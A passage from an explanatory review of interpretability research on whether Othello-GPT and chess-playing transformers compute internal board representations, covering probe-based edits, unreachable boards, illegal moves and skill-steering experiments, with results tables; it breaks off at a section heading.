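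In an example from Li and colleagues, the next layer undid a single edit, and the probe again gave the original colour. The edit had changed only the activation at the last position in the move sequence, and later attention heads could still read the unedited activations at earlier positions. The researchers therefore repeated the edit after every layer from the fourth to the last, and the original colour no longer returned.

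Starting the edits at the fourth layer was a compromise. Earlier layers don't yet contain a reliable board. When the edits began only in the deepest layers, the probe decoded the new board but the predicted moves still matched the old one, apparently because too few layers remained to compute new moves.

### Reachable and unreachable boards

The benchmark had 1,000 cases in which the edited board could arise in legal play and 1,000 in which it could not. To score a case, Li and colleagues compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most probable moves. The error was the number of illegal moves among the network's N (false positives) plus the number of legal moves missing from them (false negatives).

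Suppose the legal moves on the edited board are C3, D6 and F5, and the network's top three moves are C3, D6 and E3. E3 is a false positive and F5 is a false negative, so the error is 2. Because both lists are the same length, every false positive leaves out one legal move, and the error is always even. An average error of 0.12 therefore means at most 6% of cases contained any mistake.

Nanda and colleagues used the same measure. Instead of taking gradient steps, they added a single vector to the activation in each layer, in the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty".

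| Edit | Average error without the edit | Average error with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps, one disc flipped, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient steps, one disc flipped, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Vector addition, one disc flipped | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Vector addition, one disc erased | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Vector addition, after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |

The network did at least as well on unreachable boards as on reachable ones. Nanda and colleagues give a single average for flipped discs, without separating the two kinds of board, but erasing a disc always produces a board that can't be reached in the number of moves played. Every move adds one disc to the original four, so the board must have t + 4 discs after t moves, and erasing one leaves t + 3.

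The score can slightly overstate the network's performance, because the experimenter supplies N and the network only has to rank the legal moves above the illegal ones. It could do this and still give illegal moves too much probability. Li and colleagues also compared the network's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the legal moves, and this stricter measure showed a similar trend.

Li and colleagues flipped each disc on Othello-GPT's internal board in turn and recorded how far the probability of a predicted move fell. The largest drops nearly always came from flipping the discs that made the move legal. If the move captured discs along two lines, breaking one line didn't remove the prediction, which is correct because capturing along one line is enough to make a move legal.

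### Legal moves that appear before the board

The edits show that the network uses its internal board, but it may have other ways of finding legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probe read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's final matrix, applied to that layer's activations, ranked the legal moves correctly. If the network found legal moves only by computing the board first, the board would be correct at an earlier layer than the moves. From about move 30, the legal moves were often correct first, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The pattern remained when the probe had to read only 90% of the squares correctly, or only the discs that made the moves legal.

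Edits to the network's internal board still changed its predictions after move 30, even though a simpler rule may be good enough late in a game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several circuits, or that early layers produce a rough prediction that later layers correct using the board.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited one layer at a time and found that the edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Nanda and colleagues edited several layers at once, which may explain the difference in results.

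The same experiments show that the network does not necessarily use a board that a probe can read. Edits to the last two layers had almost no effect, although the linear probe was 99.5% accurate there. In a single-layer network, a probe could also read most of the board, but editing it did not steer the predictions.

### A stricter search for reachable boards

In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) repeated the comparison with an exhaustive search. They flipped one disc after 20 moves of a real game and looked for any legal game that ended on the resulting board with the same player to move. This single flip made the board unreachable in 555 of 1,000 cases. Another 441 boards were reachable, and the search could not settle the remaining four.

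They scored the edits on the squares whose legality had changed. If a is the distance from the network's output to the correct output for the original board, and b the distance to the correct output for the edited board, the score is

(a − b) / (a + b).

The score runs from −1, where the edit did not change the output, to +1, where the output matches the edited board. A score of 0.8 means the output is nine times closer to the new answer than to the old one.

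The researchers compared three ways of editing. The first used a linear probe and the second a nonlinear one, much as in the earlier studies. For the third, they trained a separate network to turn a board into an activation, and replaced the whole activation at the last move with that network's output.

| Edited boards | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Whole activation replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
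| One disc flipped, reachable | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| One disc flipped, unreachable | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Two discs flipped, reachable | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Two discs flipped, unreachable | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Replacing the whole activation is the most demanding test of the second step. A small edit leaves the rest of the activation in place, including whatever the network stores besides the board. The full replacement contains only what can be computed from the board, and the later layers still produced mostly the right moves.

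The linear edit and the replacement, each applied at a single layer, worked best after the fourth and fifth layers and failed from the sixth onwards. Brodjian and colleagues conclude that the network assembles the board by the middle layers and then computes the legal moves without using the earlier moves again. The results support the two-step account well in positions after 20 moves. The success of a single linear edit seems to conflict with the restored disc that Li and colleagues saw, but Brodjian and colleagues tuned the strength and layer of their edit, and a stronger edit may be harder for later layers to undo.

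### Simpler games with boards that resist editing

Brodjian and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on simplified games. In one, captured discs don't change colour, so each square always receives the same colour, and probes read the board perfectly even from a network with random weights. All three kinds of edit failed in this game.

In this simplified game, a perfect probe is weak evidence of what the network has learned, because an equally simple probe can read the board from the list of moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, count a representation of the world as learned only if an equally simple probe can't read it from the input, so the board here doesn't qualify.

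Another simplified game, again without captures, lets players place a disc next to any disc of their own, so legality depends on colour. A linear probe reads the board well, but edits with either probe failed. When the researchers flipped two discs, replacing the whole activation worked if the new board was reachable, with a score of 0.88. For unreachable boards the score was 0.65, and the output as a whole was hardly better than with no edit.

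The earlier failures seem to come from the way the board was translated into an activation, which worked only at certain points in the game, and not from an inability of the network to handle unreachable boards. When the researchers trained the board-to-activation network only on positions after 20 moves, replacements with one disc flipped scored 0.86. No game could reach any of those boards, since the number of moves fixes the number of discs of each colour. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence against the claim that a network uses a representation.

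### Networks trained on two sets of rules

The same list of moves can lead to different boards under different rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on equal mixtures of standard Othello and a variant. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a capture changes the colour of only the two outermost discs in a run. In another, DelFlank, captured discs are removed, and a player may move next to any disc of their own.

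Chawla and colleagues trained a separate probe for each game and flipped or erased discs by adding vectors along the probe's directions in all eight layers. The directions for standard Othello edited the other game's boards nearly as well as that game's own directions. This held even for DelFlank, where the two sets of directions were only moderately similar. The networks apparently represent both games' boards in largely the same form. The researchers don't report results for reachable and unreachable boards separately, and they trained each network only once.

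In the mixture with NoMidFlip, the board that the probes read was not enough to determine the predicted moves, because the second step also needs a signal about the rules. Many openings are legal in both games but imply different colours for some discs. Chawla and colleagues found a small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers that seems to decide which game's rules apply. Among moves legal in only one of the two games, those legal in standard Othello received 48% of the probability. Pushing the components towards standard Othello raised this share to 68%, and pushing them towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 1%. Adding a single direction for the game's identity in the fifth layer also shifted the predictions towards NoMidFlip, but barely changed the accuracy of the NoMidFlip board in later layers.

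These components would have been hard to find from average performance. After the researchers ablated them, the network still gave 96.4% of its probability to legal moves, down from 99.9%. But the probability it gave to moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose from 0.01% to 1.15%.

The mixture with DelFlank shows why an edited board is no evidence about the first step. Some long lists of moves are legal in both games, but random DelFlank games almost never produce them. Chawla and colleagues expected that, of 20 million DelFlank training games, about 19 would still be legal in standard Othello at move 10, and at most one after move 12. On these lists, a probe in the fifth layer read the standard board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. Pushing the second layer towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank accuracy to 77%. The network could represent DelFlank boards,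 and the rules determined which board these moves led to, but the network mostly didn't compute that board because such lists were almost absent from the DelFlank games it was trained on.

No legal sequence of moves in standard Othello leads to an unreachable board, so success on the benchmark, where the board is edited into the network's activations, can't show that the network would ever compute one from moves. Feeding it illegal moves is a separate experiment.

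### How far the edited boards are from play

Li and colleagues describe their unreachable boards as far from anything in the training distribution. No game contains any of these boards, but each differs from a position in a real game by a single square. The legality of a move can also be checked one line at a time. A line from an empty square to the edge crosses at most seven other squares, so it has at most 3⁷, or 2,187, possible patterns. The 20 million training games probably contain most of the patterns that a flipped disc creates, even if they never appear together. If the later layers check lines separately, an unreachable board may not be an unusual input for them.

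The edited model could also be producing the right moves through a pathway that stays inactive in real games. Grant and colleagues warn of this possibility for edited activations in general.

Larger edits are difficult in practice because the directions for different squares overlap. In one example from Baldwin's student research report, *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, flipping the disc on A1 should have left the legal moves unchanged. The edit also flipped B2, and the network then gave a low probability to B4, which was a legal move on the board Baldwin had intended but not on the one the probe now decoded. He successfully flipped two discs together and put a disc on an empty square, but he shows these as examples without overall success rates. He considered it infeasible to change ten or more squares this way.

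To change the whole board, Baldwin ran the linear probe in reverse and overwrote the activation with the result. In about 28,000 trials, the replacement worked best after the fourth and fifth layers, although the predictions were less clean than in an ordinary game. When the activation was replaced after an earlier layer, the network mostly returned to the real board. Replacing the whole board is a much larger change than flipping one disc, but the new boards came from other real games, so they were all reachable.

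Baldwin also changed whose turn it was, which swaps "mine" and "yours" on every occupied square. Without a pass, the number of moves determines whose turn it is, so the result is usually a state that no game reaches. In one example, an edit after the first layer produced nearly the right set of moves plus two wrong ones. The network had rebuilt the board over the following layers, with some discs in the wrong colour. Because this edit left the network to work out the board itself, the mistakes may come from that step and not from choosing moves once the board is worked out.

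The evidence so far covers unreachable boards with one or two discs changed, and whole boards taken from real games. There appears to be no published test that edits the internal board into an unreachable position differing from real play in many squares and then checks whether the model predicts the legal moves. One such position would have several discs separated from the rest, which can't happen in a real game because every new disc touches one already on the board. The two-step account still predicts a definite set of moves for this position, because the rule for legal moves applies to any arrangement of discs.

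## Othello-GPT on illegal moves and unusual move sequences

Editing Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board skips the step in which the network computes the board from the list of moves. Testing that step requires changing the moves themselves.

The obvious description of the step is a short update rule that starts with the four discs in the centre. For each move, the rule places a disc of the mover's colour on the named square, then flips every unbroken run of opposing discs that lies in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's discs. The rule takes only a few lines of code and gives the correct board in every legal game.

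### Why the network can't update the board move by move

If B(t) is the board after move t and m(t) is the move, the rule has the form

B(t) = U(B(t − 1), m(t)),

so each board depends on the finished board before it. A transformer can't follow this chain for long. Each layer can read only what earlier positions held at the end of the previous layer. Suppose the network finishes the board for move 20 in its fifth layer. The sixth layer can then use this board to finish the one for move 21, the seventh can finish move 22, and the eighth can finish move 23. The network has no further layers, but a game can have 60 moves.

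The network could still compute the board exactly in some other way. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, cite a proof that transformers with few layers can in principle represent any finite automaton, which is a system, such as Othello, that moves between a fixed set of states according to fixed rules.

Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024 that Othello-GPT uses a "bag of heuristics". On this account, separate neurons carry out many local rules, and their contributions add up to the board state. Each rule concerns a few squares and is usually, but not always, right. The network could also contain a more compact algorithm.

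### One neuron's rule

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one local rule to a neuron in the second layer. The neuron is active when A4 is the latest move and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It then pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", the label for discs belonging to the opponent of the player about to move. Discs that A4 has just captured should have this label, because they belong to the player who just moved.

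The rule is a guess. To find out whether A4 captures B4 and C4, one has to know who owned them and whether another of the mover's discs lies behind them, but the neuron only checks that the two squares are occupied. The case study covers 50 games:

| B4 and C4 after A4 is played | Games | Neuron | Effect on B4 and C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are "yours" | 37 | active | right |
| Both are occupied, but at least one is "mine" | 7 | active | wrong for at least one square |
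| At least one is empty | 6 | inactive | none |

The neuron was therefore right about both squares in 37 of the 44 games in which it was active. In the other seven, the network settled on the correct label by the fifth layer, so other components must have outweighed the neuron.

The case study also explains part of the mechanism. One neuron in the first layer responds to A4 and activates the second-layer neuron. Another first-layer neuron suppresses the second-layer neuron if B4 has not yet appeared in the list of moves, using information that three attention heads bring from earlier positions. The case study does not trace the corresponding check on C4. In the game where the investigation began, this circuit accounted for only 20% to 25% of the change in the network's representation of C4 between the first and second layers. At least two other neurons changed the representation in the same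 direction.

### How many neurons follow rules

One example doesn't show that such rules are common. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh and colleagues searched for them with decision trees. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to reach an answer, such as "if C3 is empty and D4 is yours, the activation is high". They trained one tree for each neuron on 6,000 games and allowed at most four questions in a row. The questions could be about the state of any square, the latest move or the discs it flipped.

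They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that its tree explains. In the sixth layer, R² was above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). The network still predicted legal moves well when they replaced such neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its accuracy fell sharply when they removed the neurons or fixed them at their average activations. The trees had therefore captured something the network uses to predict legal moves.

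Singh and colleagues then tested whether the neurons do what the trees describe. A move can be legal through different patterns, such as capturing discs along a diagonal or along a row. For each square, they chose two such patterns and ablated the neurons that, according to the trees, respond to one of them. If the trees are right, the ablation should reduce the move's probability more when the move is legal through that pattern than when it is legal through the other.

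| Effect on the move's probability | Targeted pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop, all 60 squares | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Falls below a tenth of its original value, all 60 squares | 28.7% | 9.4% |
| Average drop, 48 squares outside the central 16 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below a tenth of its original value, 48 squares | 34.4% | 7.9% |

The neurons had the expected effect, but the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of the targeted cases, so other mechanisms must support the same predictions.

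These results mostly concern the choice of legal moves. The neurons that trees describe well are concentrated in the sixth and seventh layers, after the network has largely computed the board state. Singh and colleagues describe the board state in the first five layers as distributed, meaning spread over many components. Their count of these neurons is therefore weaker evidence about how the network computes the board state.

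A different method finds more rules in early layers. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, studied a smaller network that plays Othello on a six-by-six board. He replaced each MLP with a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and reproduces the MLP's output as a sum of a few directions. He then fitted decision trees to predict when each direction was active. The predictions were almost perfect for 58.1% of the directions in the first layer and 1.8% in the sixth. Trees describe individual neurons less well, possibly because a neuron can mix several rules. But some of the early directions only detect that a certain move has been played, so a high share of simple rules doesn't mean that those rules determine the colours of the discs.

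### A failed test of exact flipping rules

In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, which describes his bachelor's thesis, Jim Maar tested the account in the layers that compute the board state. He first looked at the attention heads, many of which attend mainly to one player's moves and give less attention to older moves. He proposed that these heads copy each disc's colour from earlier positions, with extra weight on moves that flipped it.

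In Maar's example, the network represented the disc on D3 as the wrong colour after move 18. At the next move, attention corrected the colour, apparently using the record that move 16 had flipped this disc. Copying from several earlier moves would let the network recover from mistakes, but updating from the previous board alone would not. A simplified version of this mechanism, which Maar considers a rough approximation, gave the same colours as the real attention layers for 81.8% of occupied squares.

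He then tested whether single neurons carry out the flips. Each rule specified a direction, the number of discs to flip and the square where the line ends, such as one disc along a diagonal that ends at C2. He assigned neurons to these rules by their average activations in 10,000 games. For each move, he kept the neurons whose rules applied and replaced the activations of all other neurons in the layer with their averages. If the kept neurons carry out the flips, the network should still mark the same discs as flipped.

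It did so no better than when Maar replaced all the neurons, except in later layers, where he had kept many of them. Maar says this may be "mild evidence against" the bag of heuristics. He notes that he tested only one set of rules, that his criterion for assigning neurons could have been stricter, and that his code may contain a mistake.

His result is compatible with the neuron that responds to A4. His rules depend on who owns each disc along the line, whereas that neuron's response depends only on whether two squares are occupied. A network built from many crude rules would fail his test, because the test would remove the neurons that supply most of the answer. It also removes far more than the ablations by Singh and colleagues do. The evidence is therefore stronger against neurons that each carry out an exact flip than against local rules in general.

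### An opening missing from the training data

All of this evidence comes from ordinary games. Li and colleagues also trained a network without games that open with C5, which make up a quarter of the game tree, so these games are a mild departure from its training data. Its top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time, compared with the usual 0.01%. Li and colleagues report only this overall rate for their test games. If the test games were spread evenly over the four openings, and the error rate stayed at 0.01% for the other three, it would be about 0.05% after C5.

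Such a low error doesn't favour the update rule over local rules, because a rule about A4, B4 and C4 works equally well whatever the first move was. C5 never came first in the training data, but it often came later. Li and colleagues also point out that some boards from the missing games can arise through other move orders.

### Different routes to the same board

Vafa and colleagues argue that checking only whether a model's next move is valid can make the model look much better than it is. They describe a variant of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A model that ignores all earlier moves and picks a column at random makes a valid move in more than 99% of positions, because a move is invalid only if its column is already full.

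They therefore test longer continuations. The model should allow the same continuations after any two move orders that lead to the same board. If the boards differ, it should allow some continuations after one move order but not the other. The model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to two networks from Li and colleagues' study. One was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and the other on about 110,000 championship games. They also had both networks play whole games, always choosing the most probable move, and replaced some of these choices with other legal moves. The first row of the table comes from Li and colleagues.

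| Test | Trained on random games | Trained on championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Top prediction illegal in new games | 0.01% | 5.17% |
| Same board: all sampled continuations from one move order allowed after the other | 98% | 0% |
| Different boards: the model's distinctions that are correct | 99% | 65% |
| Different boards: true distinctions that the model makes | 100% | 27% |
| Legal games, no moves replaced | 100% | 100% |
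| Legal games, 1% of moves replaced at random | 99% | 66% |
| Legal games, 10% replaced at random | 97% | 5% |
| Legal games, 50% replaced at random | 99% | 1% |
| Legal games, 10% replaced with the legal move the model ranked lowest | 99% | 1% |

The championship network's games look perfect only when it chooses every move. An error rate of 5.17% at each move would leave only about 4% of 60-move games legal throughout, so the network's own choices apparently keep it in sequences that it handles well. When the researchers replaced 1% of the moves, an estimated 55% of games had no replacement, and roughly a quarter of the rest stayed legal.

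Replacing moves produces unusual inputs only for the championship network. The other network was trained on random games, which can include any legal game, so its inputs stayed within the training distribution even when half the moves were replaced. Its results are good evidence that it handles different move orders consistently, but they don't show what it would do outside that distribution.

The score of 0% for move orders that reach the same board also exaggerates the championship network's problem. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of move orders and counted a single disagreement as failure. If each continuation independently had a 90% chance of passing, all 30 would pass only 4% of the time. Strong players avoid many legal moves, so the network may give a bad move a probability of 1.2% after one move order and 0.8% after another. These fall on opposite sides of the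 test's 1% threshold, so they count as a disagreement even if the network represents the same board both times. On a related test with taxi routes through Manhattan, lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.0001% raised one model's score from 0.10 to 0.70. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a method for chess models that avoids such thresholds.

This objection doesn't apply to the games with replaced moves, because for those the researchers only checked whether every move was legal. The championship network did badly on that test too.

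The type of game may not have caused the difference, because the championship network also learned from far fewer games. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained several language models on different numbers of random games. GPT-2's top prediction was illegal 13.6% of the time after 200,000 games, 10.4% after two million and less than 0.1% after the full set. A network trained on as few random games as there are championship games might therefore also have done badly.

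### Why 0.01% and 7.1% are compatible

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, report a much higher figure for illegal moves by the network trained on random games, which rises to 7.1% by move 58. The main text calls it the probability that the next move is illegal. According to the appendix, however, it accumulates over the game. If p(t) is the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves at move t, the figure is the average over games of

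1 − (1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × … × (1 − p(t)).

This is the chance that a player who draws each move from the network's probabilities would have made at least one illegal move by then. Li and colleagues' 0.01% is the chance that the network's most probable move at one position is illegal.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 9.98% to each of ten legal moves in a position, and a total of 0.2% to the illegal moves. Its top prediction is legal, so the position adds nothing to Li and colleagues' error rate. But a move sampled from these probabilities would be illegal one time in 500 on average. Over 58 such positions, the chance of sampling at least one illegal move is 1 − 0.998⁵⁸, or about 11%.

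When Cao and colleagues drew moves in this way for 1,000 games, 11.5% contained an illegal move. The calculated figure is lower, perhaps because it leaves out positions after a game's first illegal move and positions where a player has to pass.

Damage to the network can also be missed if only its top predictions are checked. Maar removed most of the information that normally reaches the last MLP directly from earlier layers. The top prediction was illegal only 0.061% of the time, compared with 0.007% for the intact network on the same 1,024 games, but the network's score for identifying the full set of legal moves fell from 0.993 to 0.961. There are about ten legal moves to choose from, so a network can get several of them wrong and still rank a legal one first.

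Yuan and Søgaard report another large difference. Models trained on the full set of random games had an error below 0.1% when they generated one move, but between 2.8% and 6.2% when they generated two in a row. This is surprising because a legal first move gives the model another ordinary position. It is also hard to reconcile with the whole games that Vafa and colleagues generated, nearly all of which were legal. The two-move test may measure something other than repeated next-move prediction.

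### What the next board should be after an illegal move

The rules of Othello don't define the board state after an illegal move, but Othello-GPT always computes activations for the move and outputs probabilities for the next one.

Cao and colleagues distinguish three violations. A player can place a disc on an occupied square, place a disc on an empty square without capturing anything, or make a move that would have been legal only for the other player. The update rule can be extended to each of them in more than one way:

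| Illegal move | One possible next board | Another possible next board |
|---|---|---|
| On an occupied square | The disc there takes the mover's colour | Nothing changes |
| On an empty square, with no capture | The new disc appears and nothing flips | Nothing changes |
| Legal only for the other player | The mover's disc appears and nothing flips | The other player's disc appears and captures as usual |

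All of these extensions agree with Othello on every legal game, so the training data doesn't distinguish between them. The last one has some basis in legal games. When a player has no legal move and passes, the data doesn't mark the pass, and the other player moves twice in a row. A network could therefore treat a move by the wrong player as a sign that someone has passed.

Local rules could produce a board that matches neither extension in the table. Suppose a player places a disc on A4 when B4 and C4 are occupied, but the move captures nothing. Both conditions for the second-layer neuron hold, so it should push B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". Other components corrected such mistakes in ordinary games, but they may not do so here.

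By contrast, the network's record of which squares are occupied should remain correct after illegal moves. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* describes a simple mechanism for it, in which attention heads in the first layer pass on which squares have already appeared in the move list. The mechanism works the same way whether or not those moves were legal.

### What the activations contain after an illegal move

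Cao and colleagues took computer-generated games of random legal moves and replaced one move with an illegal one, leaving everything before it unchanged. They then trained linear probes on the activation at that move after the sixth layer. One probe classified moves as legal or illegal with 89% accuracy on new games, where guessing gives 50%. Its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random illegal move as more likely to be illegal than a random legal one, was 0.94. A second probe classified moves as legal or as one of the three violations with 78% accuracy, where guessing gives 25%.

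The activation therefore contains information about whether the last move was legal and, if not, what was wrong with it. However, Cao and colleagues did not edit this information to test whether later predictions depend on it.

The second probe did worst on moves to occupied squares, although a program could detect these by looking for a repeated move. This may be because the network records an occupied square as, for example, "C3 has appeared", which is true after both the first and second moves to C3. The network would need some further sign that the square was already occupied before the second move.

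Cao and colleagues also looked for illegal moves without training on labelled examples. If z(t) is the activation at move t, the step length is

d(t) = ‖z(t) − z(t − 1)‖,

the distance between the activations at two consecutive moves. They compared each step with the usual length at that stage of legal games. A move's score was high if the four steps starting with it were unusually short compared with the four before it.

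This score had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It was better for moves that captured nothing (0.76) than for moves to occupied squares (0.60). The overall figure rose to 0.75 when step length was measured in a sparse autoencoder's code, which lists the strength the autoencoder gives to each of its dictionary directions. This autoencoder was the best of eight kinds ranked on the same 500 games, so the 0.75 may be slightly too high.

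An AUROC of 0.68 is too low for practical use when illegal moves are rare. At the threshold that Cao and colleagues chose, the score flagged 66% of illegal moves and 32% of legal ones. If one move in 500 were illegal, then in 10,000 moves it would flag about 13 of the 20 illegal ones and more than 3,000 legal ones.

The shorter steps still give a clue about the board. Suppose black and white have ten discs each and black is about to move. If black captures three discs, they keep the label "yours", because they are white's when black is to move and black's when white is to move. The other 17 discs switch between "mine" and "yours", and the new disc changes an empty square to "yours", so 18 labels change. If black captures nothing, 21 labels change.

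A network that placed the disc and flipped nothing would therefore change more labels than usual. If step length mainly reflected these labels, illegal moves would produce longer steps, but the observed steps were shorter. This is weak evidence against the simplest extension of the update rule, because activations contain much more than the board and the score also covers the three moves after the illegal one.

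The effect of an illegal move on the activations seems to fade. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues let the network continue the game after an illegal move, and compared the result with games where they had substituted a different legal move. From about eight moves later, the two sets of activations were equally far from those of the original game, to within 0.5%. The network apparently doesn't stay in an obviously abnormal state, although equal distances don't mean that the resulting boards are equally sensible.

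Cao and colleagues don't report which board a probe reads after an illegal move, so it remains unknown whether the network follows any of the extensions in the table. A natural next experiment would be to run their probe, which read the board with 99.4% accuracy in legal games, on their games with illegal moves. Because the probe was trained only on legal games, it might misread the unusual activations, so researchers would also have to check whether the network's next predictions fit the board the probe reads.

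## Chess models on random positions and edited boards

Othello-GPT learned from random games, so it only had to predict which moves were legal. A model of human chess games also has to predict how well people play. If such a model plays badly in a strange position, its internal board may be wrong, or it may have the right board and be predicting a bad player's move.

### A model of human chess games

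In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers on 16 million games from the chess website Lichess. Each game was a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the models learned to predict the next character without receiving a board or any rules. The larger model had 16 layers and 50 million parameters, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. The smaller model had 8 layers and 25 million parameters.

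Karvonen's linear probes sorted each square into 13 classes: empty, or one of six types of piece belonging to either player. The best probe was right on 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for a probe on a network with random weights. With 64 squares on a board, 99.6% accuracy means about one wrong square in every four positions.

Another probe classified the player with the white pieces as below 1550 or above 2050 in Elo, a rating of playing strength. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on a network with random weights. An estimate of strength is useful to the model because strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position.

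### Twenty random moves

Karvonen had the models play Stockfish, a chess program, at its weakest setting, which he puts at about 1300 Elo. He counted draws as half a win. The larger model's win rate fell from 69.6% in games from the normal starting position to 16.7% in games that began with 20 random moves. The smaller model's rate fell from 49.6% to 15.7%.

Legal moves can produce all of these positions, but human games almost never contain them. Random moves can leave a player in a lost position, but they should do this to Stockfish about as often as to the model, which would push win rates towards 50%. The smaller model's win rate instead fell from 50% to 16%.

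One explanation is that the model's internal board becomes inaccurate after unusual moves, so the model chooses moves for the wrong position. The other is that the board is still accurate, but the opening looks like very weak play, so a good predictor of human games should continue with weak moves.

The skill probe's results are evidence for the second explanation, since it classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. But this result only concerns what the activations contain. The probe may also be less reliable on games with random openings, because Karvonen trained it on turns 25 to 35 of ordinary games.

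### Adding a skill direction

To find out whether the skill estimate causes the bad play, Karvonen changed it. He averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak players, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a vector v that points from weak play towards strong play. While the model played, he replaced the activation x in several layers with

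x′ = x + αv.

A positive α should make the model play better and a negative one worse. If α is too large, the model outputs illegal moves and random characters, so Karvonen used values at which more than 98% of moves stayed legal. Each win rate below comes from 5,000 games.

| Model and opening | No edit | Towards strong play | Towards weak play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
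| 25 million parameters, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 50 million parameters, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The vector v is the same in every game, so it contains no information about where the pieces are in a particular one. The extra wins from adding v therefore suggest that the model still had much of the information it needed to play well. The improvement was smaller from the normal starting position, where adding v raised the win rate by only 2.7 percentage points.

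For the larger model, the edit restored

(43.2 − 16.7) / (69.6 − 16.7),

or 50% of the lost win rate. For the smaller one, it restored 46%.

One weakness of the argument is that v may encode more than skill, since games between strong players also contain different positions from games between weak ones. For example, v might make later layers process an odd position more like an ordinary one. Running the board probe after random openings would test the first explanation directly, but Karvonen reports its accuracy only for ordinary games.

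*Playing Dumb* (2026) makes the second explanation more plausible. It studies another model, Maia-2, a chess transformer with an adjustable skill setting. When the setting changed Maia-2's moves, the chess knowledge that probes could read from the model stayed stable. Editing its low-skill activations recovered high-skill decisions.

### The half that stayed lost

In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, a blog post about these experiments, Karvonen writes that the models may generalise poorly to such unusual games, or that a better edit might recover more of their ability. A third possibility is that the models represent the board correctly and predict a strong player's moves, but have not learned which moves are strong in such positions.

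Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, provide evidence for the third possibility. Their 270-million-parameter transformer receives the current board as input, so it doesn't have to work out the position from a list of moves. They trained it on about 525 million boards labelled with the best move Stockfish found, so it had no weak players to imitate either.

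The researchers removed all boards with unusual sets of pieces, such as three white queens, from the training data. They then tested whether the model's moves were legal and whether they matched Stockfish's first choice.

| Test boards | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces of one type than at the start of a game | 97.2% | 30.5% |
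| Two bishops of one player on squares of the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Starting positions with the back-row pieces shuffled | 96.45% | 22.7% |
| King, 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights against a lone king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The shuffled starting positions cannot be reached from the normal one. Neither can boards with more than ten white knights, because White starts with two and has only eight pawns to promote. The model still played mostly legal moves in these positions, but which moves it chose changed much more than how often they were legal. The drop in agreement with Stockfish somewhat overstates how much worse the moves became, since a starting position offers several good moves and a player with 15 knights may have many ways to win.

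On a separate set of 1,000 puzzles with unusual pieces, the model made only four illegal moves. In all four, it moved a pinned piece, which must stay where it is to shield its own king. The model's moves still followed the rules for how each piece moves.

Poor play in strange positions doesn't by itself refute a description of the model's board representation, because the cause may be the model's estimate of the players' skill or the way it chooses moves. Illegal moves are harder to explain this way, because even weak players' games in the training data contain only legal moves.

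*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* reports such failures in models trained on Karvonen's Lichess games. The researchers let an opponent play random legal moves and counted the games in which the model made an illegal move or wrongly predicted that the game was over. A model with ordinary next-token training failed in 11% of games after openings from the training data, 24% after 20 random moves and almost 50% after 60. When the opponent chose moves to provoke an illegal reply, the corresponding figures were about 39%, 67% and 86%. Longer games may explain part of the increase, because many of the study's models became unreliable beyond 150 moves, the limit in training.

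Even an illegal move doesn't show that the model's internal board was wrong. In another experiment, the opponent chose moves that made the board probe as inaccurate as possible. Only 19% of the illegal moves that followed would have been legal on the board decoded by the probe. The other 81% were illegal on that board too, so errors in the decoded board could not explain them.

### Erasing a piece from the internal board

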